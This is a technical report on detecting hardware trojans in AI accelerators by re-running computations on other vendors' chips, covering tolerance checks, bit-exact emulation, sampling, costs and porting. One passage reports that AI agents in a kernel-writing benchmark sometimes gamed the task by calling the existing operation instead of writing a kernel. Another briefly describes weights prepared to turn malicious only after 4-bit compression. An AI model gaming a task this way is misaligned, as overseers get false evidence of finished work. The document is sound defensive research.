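The last column shows how many honest answers must pass without an alarm before the operator can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than the one listed. If the comparator tests every token, the rate per token must be lower than the rate per answer. With 500 tokens in each answer, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per token means about 500 alarms a day.

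In the earlier example of a model that reviews software, chip B scored "unsafe" at 3.4 and "safe" at 2.1. If a trojan made chip A write "safe", a checker with a tolerance of 0.5 would catch it, because the two scores differ by 1.3. But if B had scored "safe" at 3.0, the difference would be only 0.4 and the wrong answer would pass. A tolerance therefore lets the attacker choose the answer when the scores are close, and someone who writes the software under review may be able to make them close.

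### A separate tolerance for each operation

The comparator can use tighter limits if it compares the steps of a calculation as well as the final result. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for customers who rent computing from companies they don't trust. It divides a model into its 1,000 to 5,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications, and sets limits for each one.

Some of the limits come from mathematics. In FP32, one addition or multiplication has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If a chip adds n numbers one after another, the total error is at most about

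n × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values).

If the rounding errors are independent and as likely to go up as down, the total will almost always stay below

4 × √n × u × (sum of the numbers' absolute values).

For 4,096 numbers, the second limit is 16 times tighter.

The other limits come from measurement. The researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU, recorded how much the GPUs differed at each operation, and tripled the largest differences to get the limits. They limited the typical deviation as well as the largest, so an attacker can't shift every number by an amount that would be normal for only a few. For language models, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical ones.

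Yao and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows all the limits and adjusts the result of every operation to change the model's answer. Under the measured limits, all 1,250 attempts on each of three models failed, even with the limits loosened threefold. Under the mathematical limits, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded with the tighter formula and 12.6% with the worst-case one. There were no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, but a test of that size can't rule out 3,000 false alarms a day in a system that runs a million checks daily.

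The attack results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers picked the target tokens at random from bands of the vocabulary. Even in the closest band, the target's logit was on average about 18 below the top token's. With the limits loosened threefold, the attack on Qwen3-8B narrowed the gap by just over 2 on average, more than the 1.3 gap between "unsafe" and "safe" in the example. Attacks aimed at the second-choice token would probably have succeeded sometimes. But the attacker had to calculate tiny changes to thousands of operations for each input, which a trojan could hardly do by itself.

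When two runs disagree, TAO finds the operation responsible as follows:

1. The party that did the computation divides the operations into consecutive blocks and publishes hashes of each block's inputs and outputs.
2. The challenger repeats the blocks and picks the first one whose output exceeds the measured limits.
3. They divide that block again, and continue until one operation is left.
4. A check of that operation against the mathematical limit may settle the dispute. If the result is within that limit, several independent machines repeat the operation and vote using the measured one.

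The search took 11 to 13 rounds with two blocks per round. In a test on one model, using twelve or more blocks per round cut this to about three rounds. With two blocks per round, the challenger's total work was 0.4 to 1.2 times that of running the model once. An operator who owns both chips doesn't need the formal dispute, but the same search would narrow thousands of operations to one for its engineers to examine.

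These results don't directly apply to a cross-vendor check. All four GPUs came from NVIDIA, and the tests used FP32 with NVIDIA's TF32 mode turned off, which keeps FP32 multiplications off the matrix units. The tighter formula assumes that rounding errors occur in both directions, but NVIDIA's matrix units truncate. The operator could measure new limits for another vendor's chips, as the paper suggests for TPUs, but those limits would be much wider in BF16.

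Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for breaking near ties between tokens or experts, so that untampered chips make the same choice. That should remove many false alarms, though the scores can still be close enough to count as a tie on one chip but not on another.

### A statistical test over many tokens

In the token check described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues set a threshold for the gaps in a whole batch of tokens. To learn what gaps are normal, they collect outputs from setups they know have not been tampered with. If several kinds of GPU are acceptable, they pool the results from all of them, and a batch fails if its score falls outside the pooled range.

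A more varied pool makes the check less sensitive. With honest results from NVIDIA's A100 and H200 in the pool, the check on Llama 3.1 8B still caught all four changes tested within a few thousand tokens, including the smallest, a rise in the temperature setting from 1.0 to 1.1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest differences between the two GPUs made this small change much harder to detect than when both sides used an H200. Adding AMD chips or TPUs to the pool might hide more tampering.

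The default score also caps each gap so that rare extreme values don't dominate the average. The researchers describe other scores that give large gaps more weight and work somewhat better for rare bugs, so these are probably the better choice against a trojan that changes one token. The researchers measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch, which is fine for an occasional audit, but an operator who tests a million batches a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.

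*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* shows how a mismatch in number formats can cause false alarms. It tested the token check against an attack in which someone prepares a model's weights to behave normally at full precision and maliciously after compression to 4 bits. The check also flagged honest 4-bit versions of all three small models tested, because the trusted copy ran at full precision and compression alone made the results look suspicious. A cross-vendor check could have the same problem if chip B doesn't support the format chip A uses. The operator should then choose a format that both support, or calibrate with honest answers in A's format.

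### A budget for small deviations

An attacker can also tamper many times, keeping each change just below the tolerance. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for differentially private training, which protects the people whose data a model learns from by limiting how much each example can influence the model and adding random noise. These steps make the model less accurate, so a company might claim to train this way and then cheat.

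In their system, an NVIDIA GPU calculates the gradients. A protected area of an AMD processor, whose program outsiders can verify, repeats about a tenth of the steps, chosen secretly after the GPU has submitted its result. Without tampering, the differences between the two results are tiny on most steps but about ten times larger on a few. On those few, an example's gradient is typically right at the maximum allowed length, where a small rounding difference can have a larger effect. A single tolerance would either stop untampered training on those steps or let an attacker make changes as large as the biggest rounding differences on every step.

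The processor therefore checks a step in up to two stages:

1. It repeats the step in FP32. If the difference is small, it accepts the step but adds the difference to a running total. Training stops if the total exceeds a limit.
2. If the difference is larger, it repeats the step in FP64, which rounds much more finely. If the GPU's result is close enough to this more accurate one, it accepts the step but counts it as doubtful. Training stops if there are too many doubtful steps, or immediately if the result is still too far off.

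Ge and colleagues measure deviations in units of the maximum gradient length, and one unit has about the same effect as one completely forged step. When they trained RoBERTa, a language model, the second stage accepted deviations of up to 0.012 units. Without a budget, an attacker who used this allowance on all 14,000 or so steps could accumulate about 170 units. With the budget, the attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting more than about 5.5 units through unnoticed.

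The check catches a completely forged step only if the processor repeats that step. If it repeats a tenth of the steps, the chance of catching at least one of m forged steps is 1 − 0.9ᵐ, which is 10% for one forged step, 41% for five and 99.5% for 50. The researchers accept the risk of missing fewer than 50 because, in their tests, 50 forged steps improved the model by less than one point on all but one task. But the attackers in those tests wanted a more accurate model, and an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor might need fewer steps.

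They aimed for at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly stopping an honest training run. After fixing the limits, they tested them on one new run, for which the calculated chance was practically zero. They did no such test for GPT-2 or their image model.

The second stage also eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Suppose a quick comparison with a tight tolerance wrongly flags 1,000 of a million honest answers, and a slower, more precise one clears all but about one of those. The operator can then keep the tight tolerance and get only about one false alarm per million honest answers. The real number could be higher, because an answer that is hard for the first check may also be hard for the second.

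The checker was an AMD processor, so this system compared results from two vendors, but only one of the chips was an accelerator. An AMD accelerator could presumably do the checking instead, with new limits, since Ge and colleagues say the limits need recalibrating after any change to the GPU type or the checker's software. For inference, an operator could keep a similar running total of gaps for each customer or task, so that many small nudges to the same one would eventually raise an alarm.

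### Making two chips agree exactly

If results from untampered chips match in every bit, the comparator needs no tolerance. It can also compare hashes instead of the numbers, which saves a lot of data transfer.

Arun and colleagues do this by fixing the order of the additions. In a matrix multiplication, their library, RepOps, calculates many outputs in parallel but adds the products for each output one at a time. It uses FP32 because GPUs follow the IEEE 754 standard most widely in that format.

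The dispute system Verde compares hashes of checkpoints to find the first training step at which two runs diverged. It then compares hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs within that step to find the operation in dispute. A referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. This recomputation shows which side was wrong, and the referee will always accept the right result if at least one side is honest.

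To save storage, the two sides keep only some checkpoints and repeat the disputed stretch of training to create more. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but storing that many checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model takes several terabytes.

On an A100, RepOps made a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 58% slower at inference and 67% slower in training. It made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters 98% slower at inference and 126% slower in fine-tuning. These figures are relative to ordinary FP32 software, but most operators use BF16 on the matrix units. NVIDIA rates the A100's matrix units at 16 times the speed of its ordinary FP32 arithmetic, so the real slowdown could be much larger. The slowdown would affect all of chip A's work, because chip A also has to do the original computation in the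 fixed order.

Arun and colleagues benchmarked RepOps on four NVIDIA GPUs and published a demonstration in which a GPU and a CPU produced matching results. RepOps would probably also work on AMD GPUs, because adding products one at a time removed every difference between the results of an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210 in Fuadi and colleagues' test.

Other researchers fix the order of additions but keep using the matrix units. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, studied models in which several GPUs share each layer. Changing the number of GPUs between one, two, four and eight made Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test vary by more than 4%. Their software makes the results identical by always adding partial results in the same pairs, such as (a + b) + (c + d), whether the four parts are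 on one GPU or four. A cross-vendor check could use the same idea, because a model can run on fewer chips if each chip has more memory, but this would not remove the differences between the matrix units.

In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, researchers worked out how NVIDIA's closed-source cuBLAS library orders its additions and rebuilt its matrix multiplication in Triton, an open programming language. The two versions matched in every bit on three recent NVIDIA chips, except in cases affected by a bug the researchers found in cuBLAS. They also wrote two programs, one for NVIDIA code and one for AMD code, that check whether two compiled versions of an operation will always give identical results. Neither program compares NVIDIA code with AMD code.

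### Imitating an NVIDIA chip on a CPU

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) instead uses a program on an ordinary CPU to reproduce every rounding decision that chip A should have made. Chip A runs its normal software at full speed.

To do this, the emulator needs to know three things:

- How the matrix units align, cut off and add numbers, which other researchers had already worked out.
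- How the chip approximates functions such as exponentials. Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the chip's exponential circuit and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table.
- In what order the software combines the results. This depends on the size of the matrices, so Cankaya cataloged which method cuBLAS chooses for each size.

The emulator matched the GPU in every bit on most tests. On an A100 with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values matched in an attention block (the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens). A run through all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B also matched, on shorter inputs. The emulator matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on the other main part of a layer. The main exception was one operation on the H100 with a 100-token input, where 38% of the values differed because cuBLAS had switched to an undocumented method.

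Exact comparison can reveal changes that a tolerance would hide. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100, switching between two 4-bit formats caused a difference 27 times the normal difference between the chips. Changing the number of requests processed together caused a difference only about 1.1 times the normal one, which was too small to detect. Exact emulation would usually reveal that change.

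Emulation is slow, but an operator can use it to check a sample of answers. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day requires about three server CPUs for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many with the overhead of emulation. This sample would have a 96% chance of catching someone who tampers with one answer in a thousand, but would almost certainly miss a trojan that acts only once.

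So far, the emulator covers only inference on NVIDIA GPUs, and only for models that don't use a mixture of experts. Training is harder to emulate because some training software adds numbers in whatever order they become ready, which can change from run to run. Developers can avoid this, and some already do. Cankaya expects the method to extend to AMD's chips.

The emulator's table of exponentials records whatever the chip produced, so if a trojan changed the result for one input, the table would contain the same wrong value. An operator who suspects a trojan can find such an entry by comparing the table with exact mathematical values, since the chip's normal errors affect only the last digits.

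### Why emulation works when matching the chips doesn't

Fuadi and colleagues found that fixing the order of additions in software did not make NVIDIA's and AMD's matrix units give the same results. Software can choose the order in which it sends work to a matrix unit, but it can't change how the circuit adds and rounds within a single instruction. Verde and the emulator succeed despite this limit. Verde doesn't use matrix units, and the emulator imitates NVIDIA's with integer arithmetic on a CPU, so the checker doesn't need one.

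Exact agreement between vendors therefore slows the computation, because Verde's method leaves both chips' matrix units unused and emulation leaves the checker's unused. An AMD GPU could in principle run the emulator on its ordinary arithmetic circuits, which might be much faster than running it on a CPU, but nobody seems to have published such a version.

Few of these methods have been through a test with accelerators from two vendors:

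| Method | Hardware tested | Two vendors' accelerators? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for each operation (Yao and colleagues) | Four types of NVIDIA GPU | No |
| Statistical test of tokens (Karvonen and colleagues) | NVIDIA GPUs | No |
| Deviation budget (Ge and colleagues) | NVIDIA GPU and AMD CPU | No |
| Fixed order of additions (Arun and colleagues) | Four NVIDIA GPUs | No |
| Emulation (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*) | NVIDIA GPUs and a CPU | No |
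| Rebuilt cuBLAS (*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*) | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | No |
| Gradient comparison (Su and colleagues) | Nine types of NVIDIA GPU and AMD's MI300X | Yes |

### Is it a defect, a bug or a trojan?

Most mismatches that rounding can't explain will probably have innocent causes. Defective chips sometimes give wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's 2025 figures for Gemini 2.5 imply a rate of one corrupted training step in 6,700. At that rate, an operator who checked 1,000 random steps a day would find a corrupted one about once a week. The true rate may be higher, because Google repeated only the steps that looked suspicious.

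Software problems are also common. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. They also mention a bug that kept Anthropic's models from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

A defect in a single chip is the easiest cause to identify. Cankaya found that different cards of the same model gave identical bits with the same software and settings, even when they came from different cloud companies. A checker therefore needs no tolerance when comparing two A cards. If they differ in even one bit under identical conditions, one of them is probably faulty.

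Repeating the computation on the same A card and then on another, as described earlier, can expose temporary faults, defective cards and software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The repeats should use exactly the same batch, because a trojan's trigger may depend on it. If the A cards agree with one another but not with B, the operator could continue like this:

1. Find the first operation at which A and B differ by more than the limit.
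2. Recompute that operation in FP64 on a processor from a third company. If both chips are within the expected rounding error, the limit was probably too tight. Otherwise, this shows which chip is wrong.
3. Work out whether that chip's software or hardware caused the error.

For the last step, engineers can run the operation with different software, such as the rebuilt version of cuBLAS. If the error remains, the hardware is the more likely cause. If it disappears, the original software may have a bug, or the new software may have rearranged the numbers so that a trojan's trigger no longer occurs. To help distinguish these cases, engineers can use an emulator, which follows the original software's order of operations without using the suspect chip. If the emulator reproduces the error, the software is probably at fault. If it gives the right answer, the chip is the more likely cause.

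The search may find no single operation outside its limit even though the final answers differ. Usually this means that ordinary rounding has changed the outcome of a near tie. An attack that spreads small changes over many operations would look the same, so the operator should record such cases and look for a pattern in which answers they affect.

A trojan can look like a defect if an attacker has armed it on only one card. Heat or low voltage often makes a defective circuit fail more frequently, whereas a trojan triggered by a particular input should work the same way in all normal conditions. Operators usually return faulty cards to the vendor, but if a card's error changed an important answer in a way that would benefit someone, it makes sense to keep the card for an independent examination.

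An error that appears on every card of one model may still be a design mistake rather than tampering. Intel's original Pentium processor, for example, got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong because some entries were missing from a lookup table. Design mistakes tend to affect numbers that are difficult for the circuit, so an error that occurs only with an arbitrary string of text is more suspicious. But the outputs alone can't prove intent. Engineers would need to examine the chip or its design files, and the vendor that holds those files may be under suspicion.

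## What does a second or third vendor cost?

A cross-vendor check has two main costs. The first is repeating computations on chip B, which the operator controls by deciding how much to check. The second is getting the model to run correctly on chip B and keeping it working as models and chips change, which costs about the same whether B checks ten answers a day or ten million. Each additional vendor's chips could also leak the model.

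### The computing bill

The recurring part follows a simple formula:

added computing cost = fraction checked × relative cost of the checking run

The relative cost is the price of repeating a computation on chip B divided by the price of the original on chip A.

| Arrangement | Fraction checked | Relative cost | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1% sample | 1% | 1 | 1% |
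| 1% sample on a checker ten times as expensive | 1% | 10 | 10% |

For an operator that spends $100 million a year on computing, these arrangements add $100 million, $1 million and $10 million, respectively. An expensive checker is affordable if it checks only a small share of the work, so the operator can consider chips that it would never buy for everyday work, such as an older card from a different foundry.

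Replay is faster than generation, which makes checking cheaper, but higher precision roughly tripled the running time in one of Fuadi and colleagues' tests. The two vendors' chips may also differ in cost per token. *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that NVIDIA was up to five times cheaper per token than AMD when both ran the same open-source software and produced 150 tokens a second for each user. A checker replaying finished answers in bulk doesn't need that speed, so the gap may be smaller for checking. The gap also depends on the model. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, an AMD chip running AMD's own software beat NVIDIA's GB300 system under some conditions.

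Suppose B costs twice as much as A for the same work, higher precision triples the cost, and replay divides it by four. The relative cost is then 2 × 3 ÷ 4 = 1.5, and a 1% sample adds 1.5% to the computing bill.

The formula assumes that B's chips are busy or that the operator rents them by the hour. A model with a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each takes up a terabyte, so an operator needs several accelerators even to check one answer a day. Repeating 1% of the steps in a training run on 10,000 A chips would take about 100 equally fast B chips, if 100 chips have enough memory for the model and the optimizer's state.

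### How many answers should the operator check?

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* gives the chance of catching at least one false answer as

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the share of answers that are false and k is the number of answers checked at random. With one false answer in a thousand and 3,200 checks, this gives the 96% mentioned earlier. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. An operator with a million answers a day and one with a billion get the same assurance from 3,200 checks, although the larger operator checks a thousandth of the share.

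This means that sampling takes very little compute for a large operator. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and texts of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya estimates that 3,200 checks take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Accelerators that together sustain 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under three hours, and one current chip can easily reach that rate if the model fits in its memory. By the same estimate, texts of 100,000 tokens would take about 17 times as long. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because the estimate leaves out a part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text.

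The trouble is that a trojan doesn't have to act once in a thousand answers:

| Share of answers the trojan changes | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks | With 32,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Cankaya's calculation applies to someone who misreports a percentage of a large workload, for instance to hide a secret training run, and who has to cheat often to gain much. Someone who plants a trojan to get one malicious program approved needs only one wrong answer, and a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. Running the check for years doesn't improve those odds if the trojan never acts again.

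For this kind of attack, it makes more sense to choose which answers to check by their consequences. Suppose one answer in 500 approves a payment, releases software or changes a security setting. Checking all of these and 1% of the rest means checking about 1.2% of answers, slightly more than the plain 1% sample. The attacker would then need to find a type of answer that matters but that the operator didn't think to always check.

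AI agents make this more expensive. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it does anything important, and the token that a trojan changed may be near the beginning, so the operator would have to replay everything that led up to the action. Sessions that include important actions are also probably longer than average.

### Moving a model to another vendor's chips

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator. Kernels for NVIDIA chips often use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and don't run on other vendors' hardware. To port a model, engineers have to deal with:

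- Kernels. The new chip has different amounts of fast memory and moves data in different ways, so engineers often have to reorganize a kernel rather than translate it line by line.
- Compilers. Each vendor's compiler has its own bugs and its own list of things it doesn't support.
- Communication libraries, which move data between the chips that share a large model. NVIDIA's is called NCCL and Huawei's HCCL.
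- Number formats. If chip B lacks the 4-bit format that A uses, engineers have to convert the weights or imitate the format in software.
- Testing, which has to cover long inputs, large batches and rare settings as well as ordinary questions.

Engineers at Meta report in *KernelEvolve* (2025) that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and optimize one kernel for one kind of chip. At that rate, writing and optimizing 100 new kernels for a model would take one person four to sixteen years. A new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and can make much of the optimization obsolete. New models add to the work. For example, the attention method in DeepSeek V4, a Chinese language model, needs kernels that standard software doesn't include (Zang, Tao and colleagues, *KernelGenBench*, 2026).

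One missing operation can delay a whole model. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their input data, and if a chip lacks a kernel for one of them, Meta may have to move this preparation to separate servers with ordinary processors. In one case, the move raised the response time of the slowest 1% of requests from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A checker can tolerate the delay, but chip B would no longer check that operation. If both vendors' systems send it to the same kind of ordinary processor, a trojan in that processor could affect both results.

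*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes similar difficulties with Huawei's Ascend chips, which ran a language model that judges other models' answers and a medical model that reads images. The problems included missing operations, kernels with numerical faults, and fragile methods of dividing a model among chips.

AMD's software used to be a serious obstacle. In an earlier comparison, SemiAnalysis reported that models scored worse on AMD's software than on NVIDIA's, and attributed this to a lack of automated testing and of numerically accurate kernels. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that they once gave AMD no chance of catching up with NVIDIA and for months submitted more bug reports than anyone else. They are now much more optimistic and list better software quality among AMD's recent changes.

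The fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small operator's spending. Suppose, for illustration, that maintaining a version of the model for chip B costs $5 million a year, and that the operator checks a 1% sample of its work on chip B, where the same computation costs as much as on its main chip. A company that spends $10 million a year on computing would pay another $5.1 million, or 51%. A company that spends $1 billion would pay another $15 million, or 1.5%.

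A third vendor requires a third version of the software, but it may add almost nothing to the computing bill. The operator could have B check the sample and use C only when A and B disagree. If they disagree on one checked answer in 10,000, C's chips will run very little. C's version of the software still needs regular tests, because a version that nobody has run for six months may well fail when the operator needs it.

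### Who already uses several vendors' chips?

Some AI developers have already paid most of the fixed cost, for reasons unrelated to trojans. According to Anthropic (2026), the company trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. It matches each workload to the chips that suit it best, which it says improves performance and resilience. A trojan check would instead repeat one workload on two vendors' chips, but a company that can serve the same model on all three has already done most of the porting this requires.

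Meta runs its more than 1,500 ad-ranking models on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and on its own MTIA chips. Together, the models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day. They are much smaller than large language models, so Meta's experience may not carry over completely to those.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has contracted for 457 megawatts of computing capacity with AMD's MI455X chips over six years, though a supply contract doesn't show which models will run on them. OpenAI has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. In August 2026, Shan, Xie and Nanos watched it run several open models in OpenAI's laboratory, and its scores on a set of school mathematics problems matched those of NVIDIA chips (*OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026). The chip existed only as engineering samples at the time.

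*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the Ling 2.0 models were sometimes trained on GPUs other than NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It doesn't name the other chips, which may or may not have come from another vendor. In a comparison of the two, the average difference in the model's training error stayed within a thousandth. This is good evidence that the port worked but weak evidence against tampering, because an average over a whole batch can hide a change to a few examples.

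None of these developers describes using one vendor's chips to check another's for trojans. For a company in Anthropic's position, the main extra costs would be the repeated computations, the comparator and the time engineers spend on alarms.

### Anthropic's platform-specific bugs

Anthropic's experience also shows that using several platforms can make a fault harder to find. In September 2025 it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes three bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The other two were specific to TPUs.

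In late August, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who wrote to Claude in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.

At about the same time, Anthropic changed the code that selects tokens to fix an older problem. Google's XLA compiler had been running some steps in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so the steps could produce different results for which token was most probable. The fix removed a workaround that had been hiding another bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model settings, that method returned completely wrong results.

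Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made users' reports confusing, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

A cross-vendor token check would probably have caught both TPU bugs much sooner. If an NVIDIA GPU or a Trainium chip had replayed an English answer containing a stray Thai character, the comparator would have recorded a large gap. Finding ordinary bugs like these can offset part of the check's cost, even if no trojan ever appears.

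But each new platform brings its own bugs, and someone has to investigate the mismatches they cause. If the comparator raises 20 alarms a day and each takes two hours, that is full-time work for five engineers. The cost formula doesn't include this labor, which could cost more than the computing when the sample is small.

### Can AI do the porting?

AI models now write kernels, which could greatly reduce the fixed cost. Meta's KernelEvolve system uses AI agents that write a kernel, test it, measure its speed and try again. It also gives them documentation for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because language models' training data contains little about it. The system produced correct kernels in all 480 tests, which covered 160 standard operations on three kinds of chip. In production, its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, the most widely used software framework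 for neural networks, and development took hours instead of weeks.

Other tests had more mixed results. Zang and colleagues asked AI agents to write Triton kernels for 110 operations on six hardware platforms, two of them anonymous. Triton is a language that compilers can translate for several vendors' chips. A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test for different sizes, number formats and memory layouts. The table compares a general coding agent with one that specializes in kernels. Speed is measured only for correct kernels, relative to the existing version of each operation on the same platform.

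| Platform | Claude Code with Opus 4.6: correct | Speed | AutoKernel with GLM-5.0: correct | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Anonymous platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Anonymous platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

The general agent did about equally well on most platforms, while the specialist did much worse on platforms other than NVIDIA's. Some failures came from the platforms rather than the AI. For example, Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers.

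Claude Code needed 84 million tokens and 9 hours for the whole set on NVIDIA. On the other platforms, it needed 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens and 1.67 to 2 times as long. The entire study used 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. At that average price, the most expensive of Claude Code's six runs would cost around $230, though Opus probably costs more than the average. That is still cheap compared with weeks of expert work on each kernel. Newer models than Opus 4.6 are available, so an operator in December 2026 could probably do better than these results.

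Speed seems to be the weaker point of AI-written kernels. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports that 46.6% of correct AI-written kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch, and that a kernel's speed relative to PyTorch typically varied about twofold between machines. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that kernels written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average, but only 0.88 times as fast once PyTorch could use the GPU's faster TF32 mode and hidden tests were added.

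Slow kernels matter much less for a checker than for a chip that serves customers. If B's kernels run at 0.88 times normal speed, checking a 1% sample takes 1.14% of the serving compute instead of 1%. At 0.18 times normal speed, which is the speed of Claude Code's kernels on platform A, it takes about 5.6%. An operator can therefore tell its AI agents to write simple, correct kernels without spending tokens on optimizing them.

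Correctness matters more, and getting 96% of operations right isn't enough if the model needs the other 4%. Engineers would have to finish those or fall back on the vendor's existing versions. Agents and models also sometimes take shortcuts. Zang and colleagues' safeguards caught 43 submissions in which language models avoided the task, for instance by calling the existing operation instead of writing a new one. This could be harmless in a port, but not if the operator wanted B's kernel to be independent of the existing code. One of the three safeguards worked only on NVIDIA hardware, because the other platforms lacked a suitable measuring tool.

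Future chips may be easier for AI to program. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* describes a chip that the company designed with this in mind.

### Shared software saves money but weakens the check

The cheapest way to support several chips is to share as much software as possible. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels written in Triton. The compiler first turns a kernel into a form that doesn't depend on the chip, then into one specific to NVIDIA, AMD or MTIA hardware, then into LLVM, another common format, and finally into instructions for the chip.

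A bug or deliberate tampering in the first, general stage can affect all three chips in the same way. If someone altered that stage to change a calculation whenever certain numbers appeared, every vendor's hardware would produce the same wrong answer, and the comparator would find a match. Boeing accepted a similar risk when it ran one program on the 777's three kinds of processor, but it used three different compilers, which gave the 777 more protection than two accelerators have when they share most of a compiler.

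If only chip A has a hardware trojan, shared software doesn't help the attacker, because chip B still computes the right answer. Shared software would help an attacker who has corrupted both chips and needs their triggers and wrong answers to match, because the shared compiler could arrange the numbers in both chips in whatever way the trojans require.

There are reasons to worry less about shared software than about a shared foundry. Engineers can read the source code of an open compiler, build it themselves, compare hashes of the result with other people's builds, and replace the software in a day if they find a problem, none of which is possible with a finished chip.

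An operator could also reduce the software that the two chips share by running NVIDIA's own libraries on chip A and AMD's own software on chip B, which would leave mainly PyTorch and the model's code in common. This may not be slower. SemiAnalysis's fivefold gap between NVIDIA and AMD was for open-source software that ran on both, and AMD's own software performed differently on parts of the same model. However, engineers would have to maintain two separate systems, and differences between them would cause more false alarms.

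AI-written kernels raise the same issue. If one AI model writes the kernels for both chips, both may get an operation wrong in the same way, as programs by Knight and Leveson's students did. Using two different models might help, but they could still make similar mistakes. The same AI may also edit both hardware designs. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño and that it was applying the same approach to AMD hardware. An operator who later checks Jalapeño against an AMD chip should find out how much of each design the same AI has edited.

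### More vendors mean more ways to leak

As the earlier two-vendor example showed, a second vendor makes a leak more likely, and a third adds to the risk. Suppose again that each vendor's hardware and software, its stack, has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, and that every stack holds the complete model:

| Number of stacks | All compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
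| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

If each of three stacks has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are corrupted is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one could leak the weights is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Shared suppliers change both figures. In the extreme case, where one supplier's trojan is the only possible source of compromise and always reaches all three stacks, both chances are 1%, so the extra vendors neither protect the answers nor increase the risk of a leak.

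A compromised stack still needs a way to get the weights out. An operator can keep the checkers off outside networks and let only the comparator's verdict leave. If that verdict is one bit, match or mismatch, 3,200 checks a day can leak at most 3,200 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take almost seven million years. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about two hours, so the operator shouldn't keep keys on these machines. A trojan that signaled through false mismatches would also set off many alarms.

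Disconnecting the system doesn't stop radio signals or a technician who carries out a storage device. Encrypting the weights doesn't solve the problem either, because the accelerator has to decrypt them before using them, and a trojan inside it can read them then.

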